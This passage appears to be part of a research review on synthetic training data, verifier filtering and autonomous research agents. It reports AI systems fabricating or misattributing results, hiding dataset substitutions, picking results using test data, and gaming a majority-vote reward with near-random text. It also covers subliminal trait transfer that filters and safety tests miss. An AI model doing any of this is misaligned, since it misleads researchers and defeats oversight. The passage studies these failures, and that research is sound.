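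The web still has a smaller share of synthetic text than the datasets in the experiments where accumulating data prevented collapse. Gerstgrasser's accumulated datasets were 75% synthetic by round 4. But those models were tiny and wrote children's stories, so the results can't show how a large model would be affected if a quarter or half of its training text were AI-generated.

Developers also add synthetic text to training data on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data. A developer who follows such a recipe chooses the subjects, the prompts and the model that generates the text. AI text from the web comes from many models with unknown prompts and is usually unlabeled.

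### False claims and average loss

Shumailov's, Gerstgrasser's and Kazdan's teams measured perplexity, loss or variance. These measures describe a distribution as a whole, so a single false claim can easily leave them almost unchanged. Suppose a test set of a million tokens mentions scanning electron microscopy once. A good model gives the word "scanning" a probability of 90% there, while a model that has learnt the false term "vegetative electron microscopy" gives it 1%. The loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 4.6, but the average over the whole test set rises by only 0.0000045, which is too small to show up in Gerstgrasser's results because the losses are rounded to 0.01.

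Learning an error can improve a model's test score. If a badly digitised article containing a false term appears in both the training and test text, a model that reproduces the term predicts the test text better than one that corrects it.

A model can produce false statements without collapsing. In the sample about church towers, generation 0, which had trained only on real articles, reproduced Wikipedia's style but described a church from the late 19th century as "18th-century".

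The sampling process behind collapse also doesn't depend on which answers are right. Suppose that 90% of the documents on some question give the right answer and 10% a wrong one, and that each generation trains only on a finite sample of the previous one's output. The shares drift at random until only one answer is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so the wrong answer is left in 10% of cases. Averaged over many such questions, errors propagate but the error rate doesn't change.

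A lower temperature changes that, because it favours whichever answer is more common. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In an idealised case where the answer is a single choice and there is no random drift, a wrong answer that starts at 40% falls to 31%, 16% and then 4% over three generations, while one that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. Repeated training would then remove rare mistakes but strengthen popular misconceptions, and the text would become more uniform in both cases.

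There is little direct evidence on how factual accuracy changes over generations. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites an earlier experiment in which repeatedly retrained language models showed a "fluency-versus-facts divergence", apparently meaning that their accuracy declined faster than their fluency. To test this thoroughly, researchers could plant invented facts and matching falsehoods in the original data at known frequencies, train several generations under each regime, and ask every model the same questions. This would show separately how long rare facts last and whether common errors become more frequent.

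Such a test might also reveal a drawback of accumulation, because keeping the original data preserves its mistakes as well as its variety. The digitised articles that contain "vegetative electron microscopy" date from the 1950s, so a developer who protects a model from collapse by always including human text from before ChatGPT will always include those articles too.

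## Filtering synthetic data with an imperfect verifier

In most of the collapse experiments, each model trained on the previous model's unfiltered output. Developers who generate training data on purpose usually filter it first, for example by running generated code, comparing answers with known solutions or having another model grade the text. Whether filtering helps depends on how often the generator is right and on which mistakes the verifier lets through.

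### How much a filter improves the data

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A verifier passes 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 665 right answers and 90 wrong ones. About 88% of the kept answers are right, up from 70%.

If a second verifier has the same pass rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it keeps about 632 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, so about 96% of what remains is right. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it passes all 755 answers and the share stays at 88%. Many real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If the second verifier passes two thirds of the 90 wrong answers, perhaps because it learnt from similar data, the share rises to only about 91%.

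Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when a new model can learn from a mixture like this. (The lead author is not the Feng of the Erdős study.) They analysed a task in which a model sorts examples into two classes, and they assumed unlimited synthetic data. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, φ the share of right answers that the verifier passes, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it passes. The new model learns the task perfectly if p is below

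p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and learns everything backwards if p is above it.

After filtering, the ratio of right to wrong answers is (1 − p)φ to pψ, and the two are equal when p = p*. So the new model succeeds if most of the kept answers are right. In the example, p* is 0.76, so the generator could be wrong up to 76% of the time. The threshold p* is 1 with a perfect verifier and 0.5 with no verifier.

By this rule, the example doesn't need a filter, because only 30% of the original answers are wrong. But Feng's team expects perfect accuracy only with unlimited data. In simulations with limited data, better verifiers gave better models, but a larger training set didn't always help. With one weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

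### Eigenvalues and news summaries

The team then tried a task with exact answers, computing the eigenvalues of small matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and ordinary software can calculate them, so grading is easy. A model trained on 200,000 examples gave answers within 1% of the correct values for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19% of the time.

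Without a filter, new models trained on up to 10 million of the generator's answers did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues also weakened the verifier by letting through a random share of the wrong answers. The new models began to outperform the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to passing every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. That implies only about a third of the training answers were right. The theory puts the switch at the generator's error rate. The team describes 0.65 as close to that rate, but the rate was about 80%. One likely reason for the gap is that a task with two classes has only one possible wrong answer per example, so mistakes reinforce each other. Wrong eigenvalues can be off in different directions, and some are close enough to still be useful for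 training.

For a second test, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The fine-tuned model then summarised all the articles, and three different selectors chose which summaries to keep for training. The first selector scored each summary by how many words it shared with the professional one. Training on the highest-scoring eighth produced a better model than training on all the professional summaries. The measure is crude, though, because a summary that gets one name wrong scores almost as high as one that gets it right.

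The other two selectors were language models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which each kept the summaries they found most predictable. Llama 2's selection improved on the generator. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selection was about as good as a random one. Feng's team suggests that Llama 2 selected summaries that were easy to learn from, while Llama 3's scores were less closely related to the quality of another model's output. Self-selection also benefited from new material, because the generator had trained on only an eighth of the articles.

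Independence from the generator is not enough to make a good verifier. A coin toss is independent of every generator, but it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the share of wrong answers in the data stays the same.

### Repeated filtering

One round of filtering can help even if later rounds do harm. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a repeated cycle in which a model generates data, a verifier filters it, and the model retrains on what is left. In the paper's mathematical example, the model estimates the weights of a linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights and accepts data points that lie close enough to what those weights predict.

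In the first round, filtering removes many of the random errors that come from having little real data, but it also adds the verifier's bias. If the bias is small, the estimate improves. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades, and the estimate converges to the verifier's weights if the amount of filtered data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

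A made-up example shows how early progress can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and the first model estimates 8. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's value, so the estimates run 8, 8.6, 9.1, 9.5, 9.8 and 10.0. After five rounds the model is almost exactly right, and someone who stopped checking there would conclude that the method worked. But further rounds move the estimate past the true value, and it reaches 10.97 after 20 rounds.

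The team saw lasting gains with a good verifier in an experiment on handwritten digits. A small image generator began with 500 real images. In each round, a second network scored the generated digits for realism, and the generator retrained on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.2 on a standard error measure, where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the strongest verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator indirectly got information from them. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. The verifier also tended to reject digits that were hard to generate, which limited variety.

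*Spend Wisely* (2025) found that performance on mathematical reasoning similarly rose and then fell when every round used the same amount of filtered data. Increasing the amount each round usually avoided this, though some models still declined after very long training.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

If no outside verifier is available, a developer can use the model's own consensus. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, batches of 16 problems and had it write 32 solutions to each. Without showing the model the real answers, they treated its most common final answer to each problem as correct and rewarded every solution that ended with it. Training then made the rewarded solutions more likely.

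At first this worked almost as well as training with the real answers. The team trained on three sets of problems and tested on competition problems that the model had not seen. With all three training sets, consensus training at its peak roughly doubled the model's original accuracy, and with two of them it matched the peak from training with real answers.

On the third and harder set, DAPO (about 17,400 problems), test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept improving in training with real answers. Around the time of the fall, the rate of agreement jumped because the model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward, since all 32 solutions agree. Training on an easier set, MATH, ended the same way after more than two passes through the data.

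Judged by reward alone, the model appeared to be improving fastest just as it was failing. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example from another run in which the model reasoned correctly but then answered "0" to match the consensus.

Shafayat's team found several ways to prevent or delay the fall in accuracy. Holding back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their real answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Taking the majority answers once from the original model, instead of updating them during training, kept accuracy stable. Accuracy also held up through three passes when the team trained on the easiest third of the problems, identified by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

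*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested longer training on several combinations of models and subjects. With majority voting, only one combination stayed stable, a small mathematics model trained on mathematics.

The method's success is also puzzling. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer pushes the model towards the answer it already gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, training should gradually eliminate the right one.

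Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the updates from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. They examined 76 problems on which the majority vote was wrong, and for 82% of them the combined update still made the right answer more likely.

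Wrong majorities do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions. Treat each problem's push as an arrow of length 1. If the average similarity between arrows is ρ, the combined arrow for B problems has a length of

√(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

The sum of 256 unrelated arrows of length 1 (ρ = 0) has length 16. The pushes from real answers had a similarity of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right, which gives a sum of length about 41. With ten times as many problems, the length rises to 51 for unrelated arrows and 383 for arrows with that similarity, so the useful signal increasingly outweighs the noise. If the errors also share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and a larger batch doesn't remove them.

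Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards. When they reversed up to 30% at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share using one rule for every problem, based on solution length, the update lost that direction. The number of wrong labels therefore matters less than whether they are wrong in the same way.

This fits Shafayat's results, since a model that gives the same answer to every problem makes errors that are as similar as possible. It doesn't show that consensus training is safe over a long run, because Wilson's team measured the similarity of errors only at the start and after 10 and 20 steps. By step 20 the model had seen about 5,100 problems, while Shafayat's model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Training with real answers also still ended with better results than consensus training. Wilson's team expects consensus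 to fail on widely held misconceptions, where many wrong answers have a common source.

### Traits that pass through a content filter

Training data can change a model's traits even if every item passes the filter. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. A model with some trait, such as a favourite animal, generates data unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that data picks up the trait.

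*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Cloud's team instructed a model (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output and used it to fine-tune another copy of the same model (the student). The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another experiment, a teacher that had learnt harmful behaviour passed it to the student, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that students picked up violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence.

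In Cloud's experiments, this happened only if the teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One hypothesis is that a model's outputs are entangled, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student that learns to produce those numbers would also become more likely to say "owl", but only if its own weights link the same numbers and words.

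In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) produced the same kind of effect without a teacher, by training models on random numbers and choosing which numbers counted. The most effective numbers differed between models. The note is preliminary, and they chose the numbers to produce the effect, but their result suggests that a verifier could pass on a bias purely through what it selects.

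A content filter checks each item for objectionable material, and a list of numbers contains none. The signal may be some numbers appearing slightly more often across thousands of lists. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

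Better filters for meaning don't solve this either. Gisler's team had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. One language model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to dolphins. A second model's judgments differed from the first's on only about 2% of a sample. A student model trained on the filtered paraphrases still chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on an ordinary model's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles and small or statistically uncertain for elephants, wolves and owls.

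Other teams have found the effect real but unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma 3, but found almost no effect in the French model Ministral. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

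It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One Qwen model, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the default system prompt. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% of a copy without this training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the LoRA finding explains the results for OpenAI's models.

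Because the trait depends on the system prompt, it is less likely to appear but also easier to miss. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen models, all fine-tuned with LoRA. Each model after the first was a fresh copy of the base model trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten, so the trait propagated without being amplified. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

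Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still shifted in the owl direction on every question. A safety test that used a different prompt from the training data could miss a trait like this.

Developers can probably lower the risk by generating data with a model that has a different base from the student's, but Vo and colleagues cite a newer experiment in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits, since inspecting the data may not reveal them.

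### What different verifiers can decide

None of the usual verifiers is designed to detect hidden traits, and they also differ in which ordinary errors they can rule out.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program test | The code gives the expected result on the tested inputs | Other inputs, or the expected result itself |
| Formal proof | The statement, as written in code, follows from the accepted axioms | Whether it is the statement that somebody meant to prove |
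| Lookup | A matching record exists | The record, or whether the source supports the claim |
| Human expert | A competent person found no fault | Subtle errors, or beliefs that the expert shares with the author |
| Model judge | The output resembles what the judge treats as good | Any error that the judge and generator have in common |

Program tests and formal proofs give the strongest evidence because their results don't depend on how convincing the output looks. But people may test something narrower than they need. For example, when van der Weijden's team had models generate chess moves, their filter checked the notation but not whether the moves were legal. Even a normally prompted model rarely wrote a fully legal sequence, so illegal moves probably entered the training data, though a chess program could have caught them all.

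Lookups are just as easy to run, but they are only as reliable as the database, and Google Scholar has records of papers that don't exist. Human experts can tell when an answer addresses the wrong question, the main fault in 50 of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, but they are too slow to check millions of training examples. Model judges can check almost anything at that scale, so developers use them for essays, summaries and advice, where no exact test exists. These are also the tasks where a shared misconception is hardest to notice.

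A developer who keeps only what a strict verifier can confirm will end up with a training set full of mathematics and code. To include other subjects, the developer has to accept a weaker verifier and should at least measure how weak it is. Experts can grade a random sample of the generator's output, and their grades can be compared with the verifier's decisions. Unlike in the Erdős study, the sample has to include outputs that the verifier rejected, because these show how many right answers it wrongly rejects.

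## Research agents that write whole papers

A research agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps of a research project, such as searching, coding and writing. Some agents now take a project from the first idea to a finished paper. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can become an assumption behind every later step.

Most systems go through the same stages. The agent proposes an idea, searches the literature and turns the idea into a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It then writes code, runs it, analyses the results and writes the paper. If the plan uses a dataset that is too easy to show a difference between two methods, the code can still run correctly and the paper can still report its output accurately. Comparing each stage with the previous one would miss the mistake, because it is in the plan.

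### Four attempts and one accepted paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, revised failed projects and outlined the paper. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 to run the experiments and write the text. All three models date from 2025.

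| Project | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Can game-playing agents learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners? | The agent wrote simplified prototypes and kept going back to an outdated library |
| WM-1 | Can a planning method learn to allow for chance events? | The agent dropped the planning method and used a test that was too easy |
| WM-2 | Can a model learn about its surroundings without reproducing every pixel? | Errors in the plan and the code made the comparison meaningless |
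| AS-1 | Do inconsistent answers reveal an attempt to get around a chatbot's safety rules? | The method failed, and a conference accepted a paper about why |

WM-2 is the clearest example of how errors pile up. It concerned world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change so that a program can practise in the predicted environment. An existing world model called Dreamer learns partly by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The agents proposed comparing a separate vision model's representations of the images instead, so that the world model would learn what matters in a scene and ignore fine visual detail. A researcher who worked on one of the source papers said he had tried this early on, and warned that such comparisons can lose detail a program needs for control.

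The first error was in the plan, which had Dreamer learn from a fixed set of frames recorded while a program acted at random. Dreamer has to collect its own data as it improves, so the frames covered few of the situations it needed to learn about. Then the coding agent rewrote Dreamer in a different programming framework because its instructions mentioned modern practice. The rewritten version at first produced images of 31 × 31 and 79 × 79 pixels when it needed 64 × 64.

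The new code also replaced the real rewards with zeros, so the part of Dreamer that estimates future reward had nothing to learn. Training became unstable, and the plots showed zeros. Finally, one command cut the connection between the new image comparison and the part of the model it was supposed to train, so the experiment could not have tested the idea even with working rewards.

The rewritten Dreamer scored 95% below established results, yet the agent still compared the new method with it. No agent declared the test invalid until the evaluation agent did so at the end. Checking Dreamer's score against the published one before adding anything new would have exposed the problem much earlier.

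Trehan and Chopra sort the failures into six kinds. The models fell back on habits from their training data, such as using old libraries. They simplified the method when the code ran into trouble, and they lost track of earlier decisions in long projects. They announced success when the results showed failure. They also lacked practical knowledge of the field and had poor judgement about what makes a good experiment.

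Simplifying the method is especially risky for later readers. In WM-1, the planning method was so slow that less than 1% of the training steps finished in an hour. Claude Code switched to a simpler standard method, but the project kept the original method's name. The evaluation agent noticed the mismatch, and without that check a paper could have credited its results to a method that nobody had run.

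The evaluation agents often reported good news and ignored obvious faults. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the agents reading the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. An evaluator that relies on a summary repeats its errors, like a second verifier that makes the same mistakes as the first.

AS-1 went better, partly because the researchers chose an idea that needed only data analysis. The agents tested whether attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules make its answers vary more in meaning. Using this variation to detect the attempts missed 85% to 98% of them, mainly because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time. The revision agent then turned the project into a study of why the method fails. The first new hypothesis was that the method would do worse than simpler ones on a standard test set that the agents had planned to use for the original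 idea. If they had already seen the method fail there, this hypothesis was less of a prediction than it appears. Other hypotheses covered new tests.

The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Three AI systems and one human reviewed it, and one of the AI reviewers recommended strong acceptance and found "no significant weaknesses". Trehan and Chopra had already stepped in because the first draft played down faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results. The acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what the agents would have published alone. The study covered only four ideas and had no controlled comparisons, so it can't show how common each failure is.

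### Controlled tests of two systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They used the default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the AI Scientist's coding model.

The team looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing flattering measures of success, and reporting only the best of many results. They invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. The systems had to sort rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "the fourth shape is red and the number of squares is even".

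For the benchmark test, each system chose from 20 datasets with coded names, listed in random order. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. When The AI Scientist was given only the names, 18% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets. That share rose to 47% when it was also given the best previous score on each dataset, apparently because the high scores led it to choose easier ones.

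The team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to look for leakage. A system that learns the hidden rule perfectly should then score about 80% or 70%, since it will disagree with the flipped labels. The AI Scientist exceeded this ceiling in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them. One of the five scores was only 0.3 percentage points above the ceiling, which could be chance, but a score of 100% is impossible on the data the system received.

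The AI Scientist had not trained on the test labels, though. In those five runs it had used a smaller sample of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes left this out. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper. Without that disclosure, a reader would have assumed the scores came from the full benchmark.

The team found no sign that either system chose measures because they made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order of the measures in the instructions. When one of the two requested measures came first, the system reported only that one in all 20 runs, and when the other came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported neither requested measure in 16 of 40 runs and used its own instead.

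The fault was clearer in how both systems selected results. Machine learning researchers usually fit a model on training data, choose between versions on validation data and keep the test data for one final estimate. In both systems, the internal scoring had access to test results while the system was choosing what to pursue. Luo's team gave each system five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on all three kinds of data, and then reversed only the test scores.

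| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A made-up example shows why this inflates results. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that are all truly 70% accurate, on a test set of 1,000 examples. Each score has a standard deviation of

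√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points,

and the best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high. The paper would report about 72.7% for a method that is no better than the others. With 10,000 test examples, as in Luo's experiment, the gain shrinks to about 0.9 points. It is smaller still if the methods tend to get the same examples wrong.

The reversal shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't show how much this inflates results in ordinary papers. Validation and test scores usually agree, so either would often lead to the same choice.

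Nihar Shah, one of the three researchers, presented the results at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver in May 2026. The results were already in the 2025 preprint, so the talk adds no evidence about newer models. Library Learning Space (2026) describes the systems as making up data and "p-hacking", or running an experiment repeatedly and reporting only the best outcome. The made-up data were the datasets that the systems generated and did not always disclose. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* calls this behavior misconduct.

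### What reviewers learn from logs and code

Little of this is visible in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each of the four faults in 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code.

That may overstate the benefit. Leakage and selective measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted examples by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. Accuracy rose by 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for selective measures, but by about 15 to 17 points for the other two faults. When an agent makes the mistake itself, its log may not show it as clearly.

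Even with everything available, the detector flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a given fault, the detector would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the others, so only 22% of its flags would be right. That is still useful for deciding which papers to inspect first. With the paper alone, about 11% of flags would be right, which is hardly better than picking papers at random.

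Logs and code also let a human reviewer settle a doubt by rerunning part of the work, which careful reading can't replace. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for AI-generated research.

### Counting fabrications

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers against the papers' code. It defines a fabrication as a mismatch between the method described in the paper and the code, or between the reported results and what the code produces. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so an honest bug can count.

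Their checker is itself a coding agent. It lists the numbers and figures in a paper, looks for contradictions in the code and stored results, and runs the experiments if it still can't tell whether a claim holds. It verified 50.0% of the claims and classed 21.2% as fabricated. It could not reach a verdict on the other 28.8%, usually because code was missing or the evidence was insufficient.

| Source of papers | Claims verified | Claims fabricated | Claims not settled | Papers with a fabrication |
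|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science 2025, accepted | 19.8% | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science 2025, rejected | 30.0% | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

The 2024 system ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MLR-Agent ran on models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models behind the Agents4Science papers and FARS are not known.

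Fabricated claims made up 11.7% of all claims in the accepted conference papers and 53.6% in the rejected ones, but this comparison makes the accepted papers look better than they should because the checker could settle fewer than a third of their claims. Of the claims it settled, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones, so the accepted papers still did better, but by much less.

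About four fifths of the fabrications were in the experiments. One paper defined the success rate as the share of trials in which a program reached its goal, and reported 85.5%, but the code just started from 0.85 and added random variation. One script like this can fill a whole table, so fabricated claims tend to cluster, which makes the share of affected papers a useful second measure. A FARS paper reported a gain of about 10 percentage points in its text, while its results file showed 2.2.

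In a sample of 30 papers, the checker flagged 144 fabrications, and human experts confirmed 142 of them. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many it missed, but a second version, running OpenAI's Codex, flagged 337 in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If the two versions counted claims in similar ways, the first version, which produced the published rates, missed at least 128, or nearly half. The true rate of fabrication is therefore probably higher than 21.2%.

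AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims. Most of the reviews that did so spotted contradictions within the paper, and only 4% compared the paper with its code. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) study whether a research agent can deliberately write unsound papers that fool AI reviewers.

FARS, the newest system, had by far the lowest rate. Chen's team attributes this to better models and a more elaborate design but can't separate their effects. FARS's developers don't rely on automated review either. They say in *FARS* (2026) that current AI reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content, and they pair human reviewers with an audit of each paper's files.

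### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number in a paper can be wrong even if the agent did compute it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The team traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

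Chen's team would call a misattributed number a fabrication, while Alfaqeeh's team reserves that word for numbers with no source at all. The distinction affects how to catch these errors, because searching the files for the number would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. Checking only that a cited work exists has a similar flaw, since it passes a real paper that does not support the claim.

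The team therefore wrote a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the results files. It certified 85 numbers, and human readers agreed with 78 of them. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it evaluated, and most of the rest were also traceable. A reviewer can rely on a certification but should not treat the lack of one as evidence of misconduct.

The pass rate of 21 in 135 also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the original judge had.

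An agent can introduce errors when it writes up sound research. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) gave writing agents an overview of a study and checked the resulting papers against the facts. With a longer overview, the average hallucination score fell from 9.8 to 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.8 to 5.8 for Sonnet 4. The test covered only 12 papers, but it suggests that agents make up some details when earlier stages give them too little information.

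### Evidence from newer models

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of a 2026 model in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, so nobody could look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

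Both rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. One agent got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error.

The agents concluded too much from weak experiments. One had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few ways to detect, from a model's internal workings, that its input data had changed. When those failed, it concluded that no such signal was useful, which the expert reviewer called "a huge leap". The rest of the project then supported that claim. A reader who trusted the claim might abandon a promising approach, even though the paper reported its numbers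 honestly.

The agents also received many of the right criticisms from AI reviewers, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. This doesn't prove that it had good judgement, since it might have rejected any paper.

The human reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher. The test also covered only two questions. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding system, gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

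*PRBench* (2026) is less reassuring about honest reporting. Its agents tried to reproduce published physics papers. When their code failed or ran too slowly, some agents filled the output files with rough approximations, fixed values or hand-fitted curves. The files had the right format, so it was hard to tell that the numbers were false without reading the code. In one task, several results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

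Agents may behave better when they are explicitly asked to fabricate a result. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor made a request that would have required changing a recorded result from 0.710 to 0.85. Two agents, one running Kimi-K2.6, refused and left the file unchanged. Only one refusal used the wording the grading program searched for, so a check of the text alone could have misjudged the other. Refusing an explicit request for misconduct is also much easier than handling broken code when nobody has mentioned fabrication.

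Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two more studies from 2026. In InnovationEval, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, disclosing this only in passing or not at all. In the other study, Eulig reports that research agents may defend explanations that their own data contradict. This resembles the overconfidence in Trehan and Chopra's experiments with 2025 models.

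*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Claude Fable 5 helped a researcher with the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the results files, but the text around them made three unsupported claims about the study's design, including a false account of what one program was for. The researcher noticed the inconsistencies and checked the source documents. This is one person's account of one session, but checking every number in the tables would have missed all three errors.

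### Whether anyone has built on a flawed agent paper

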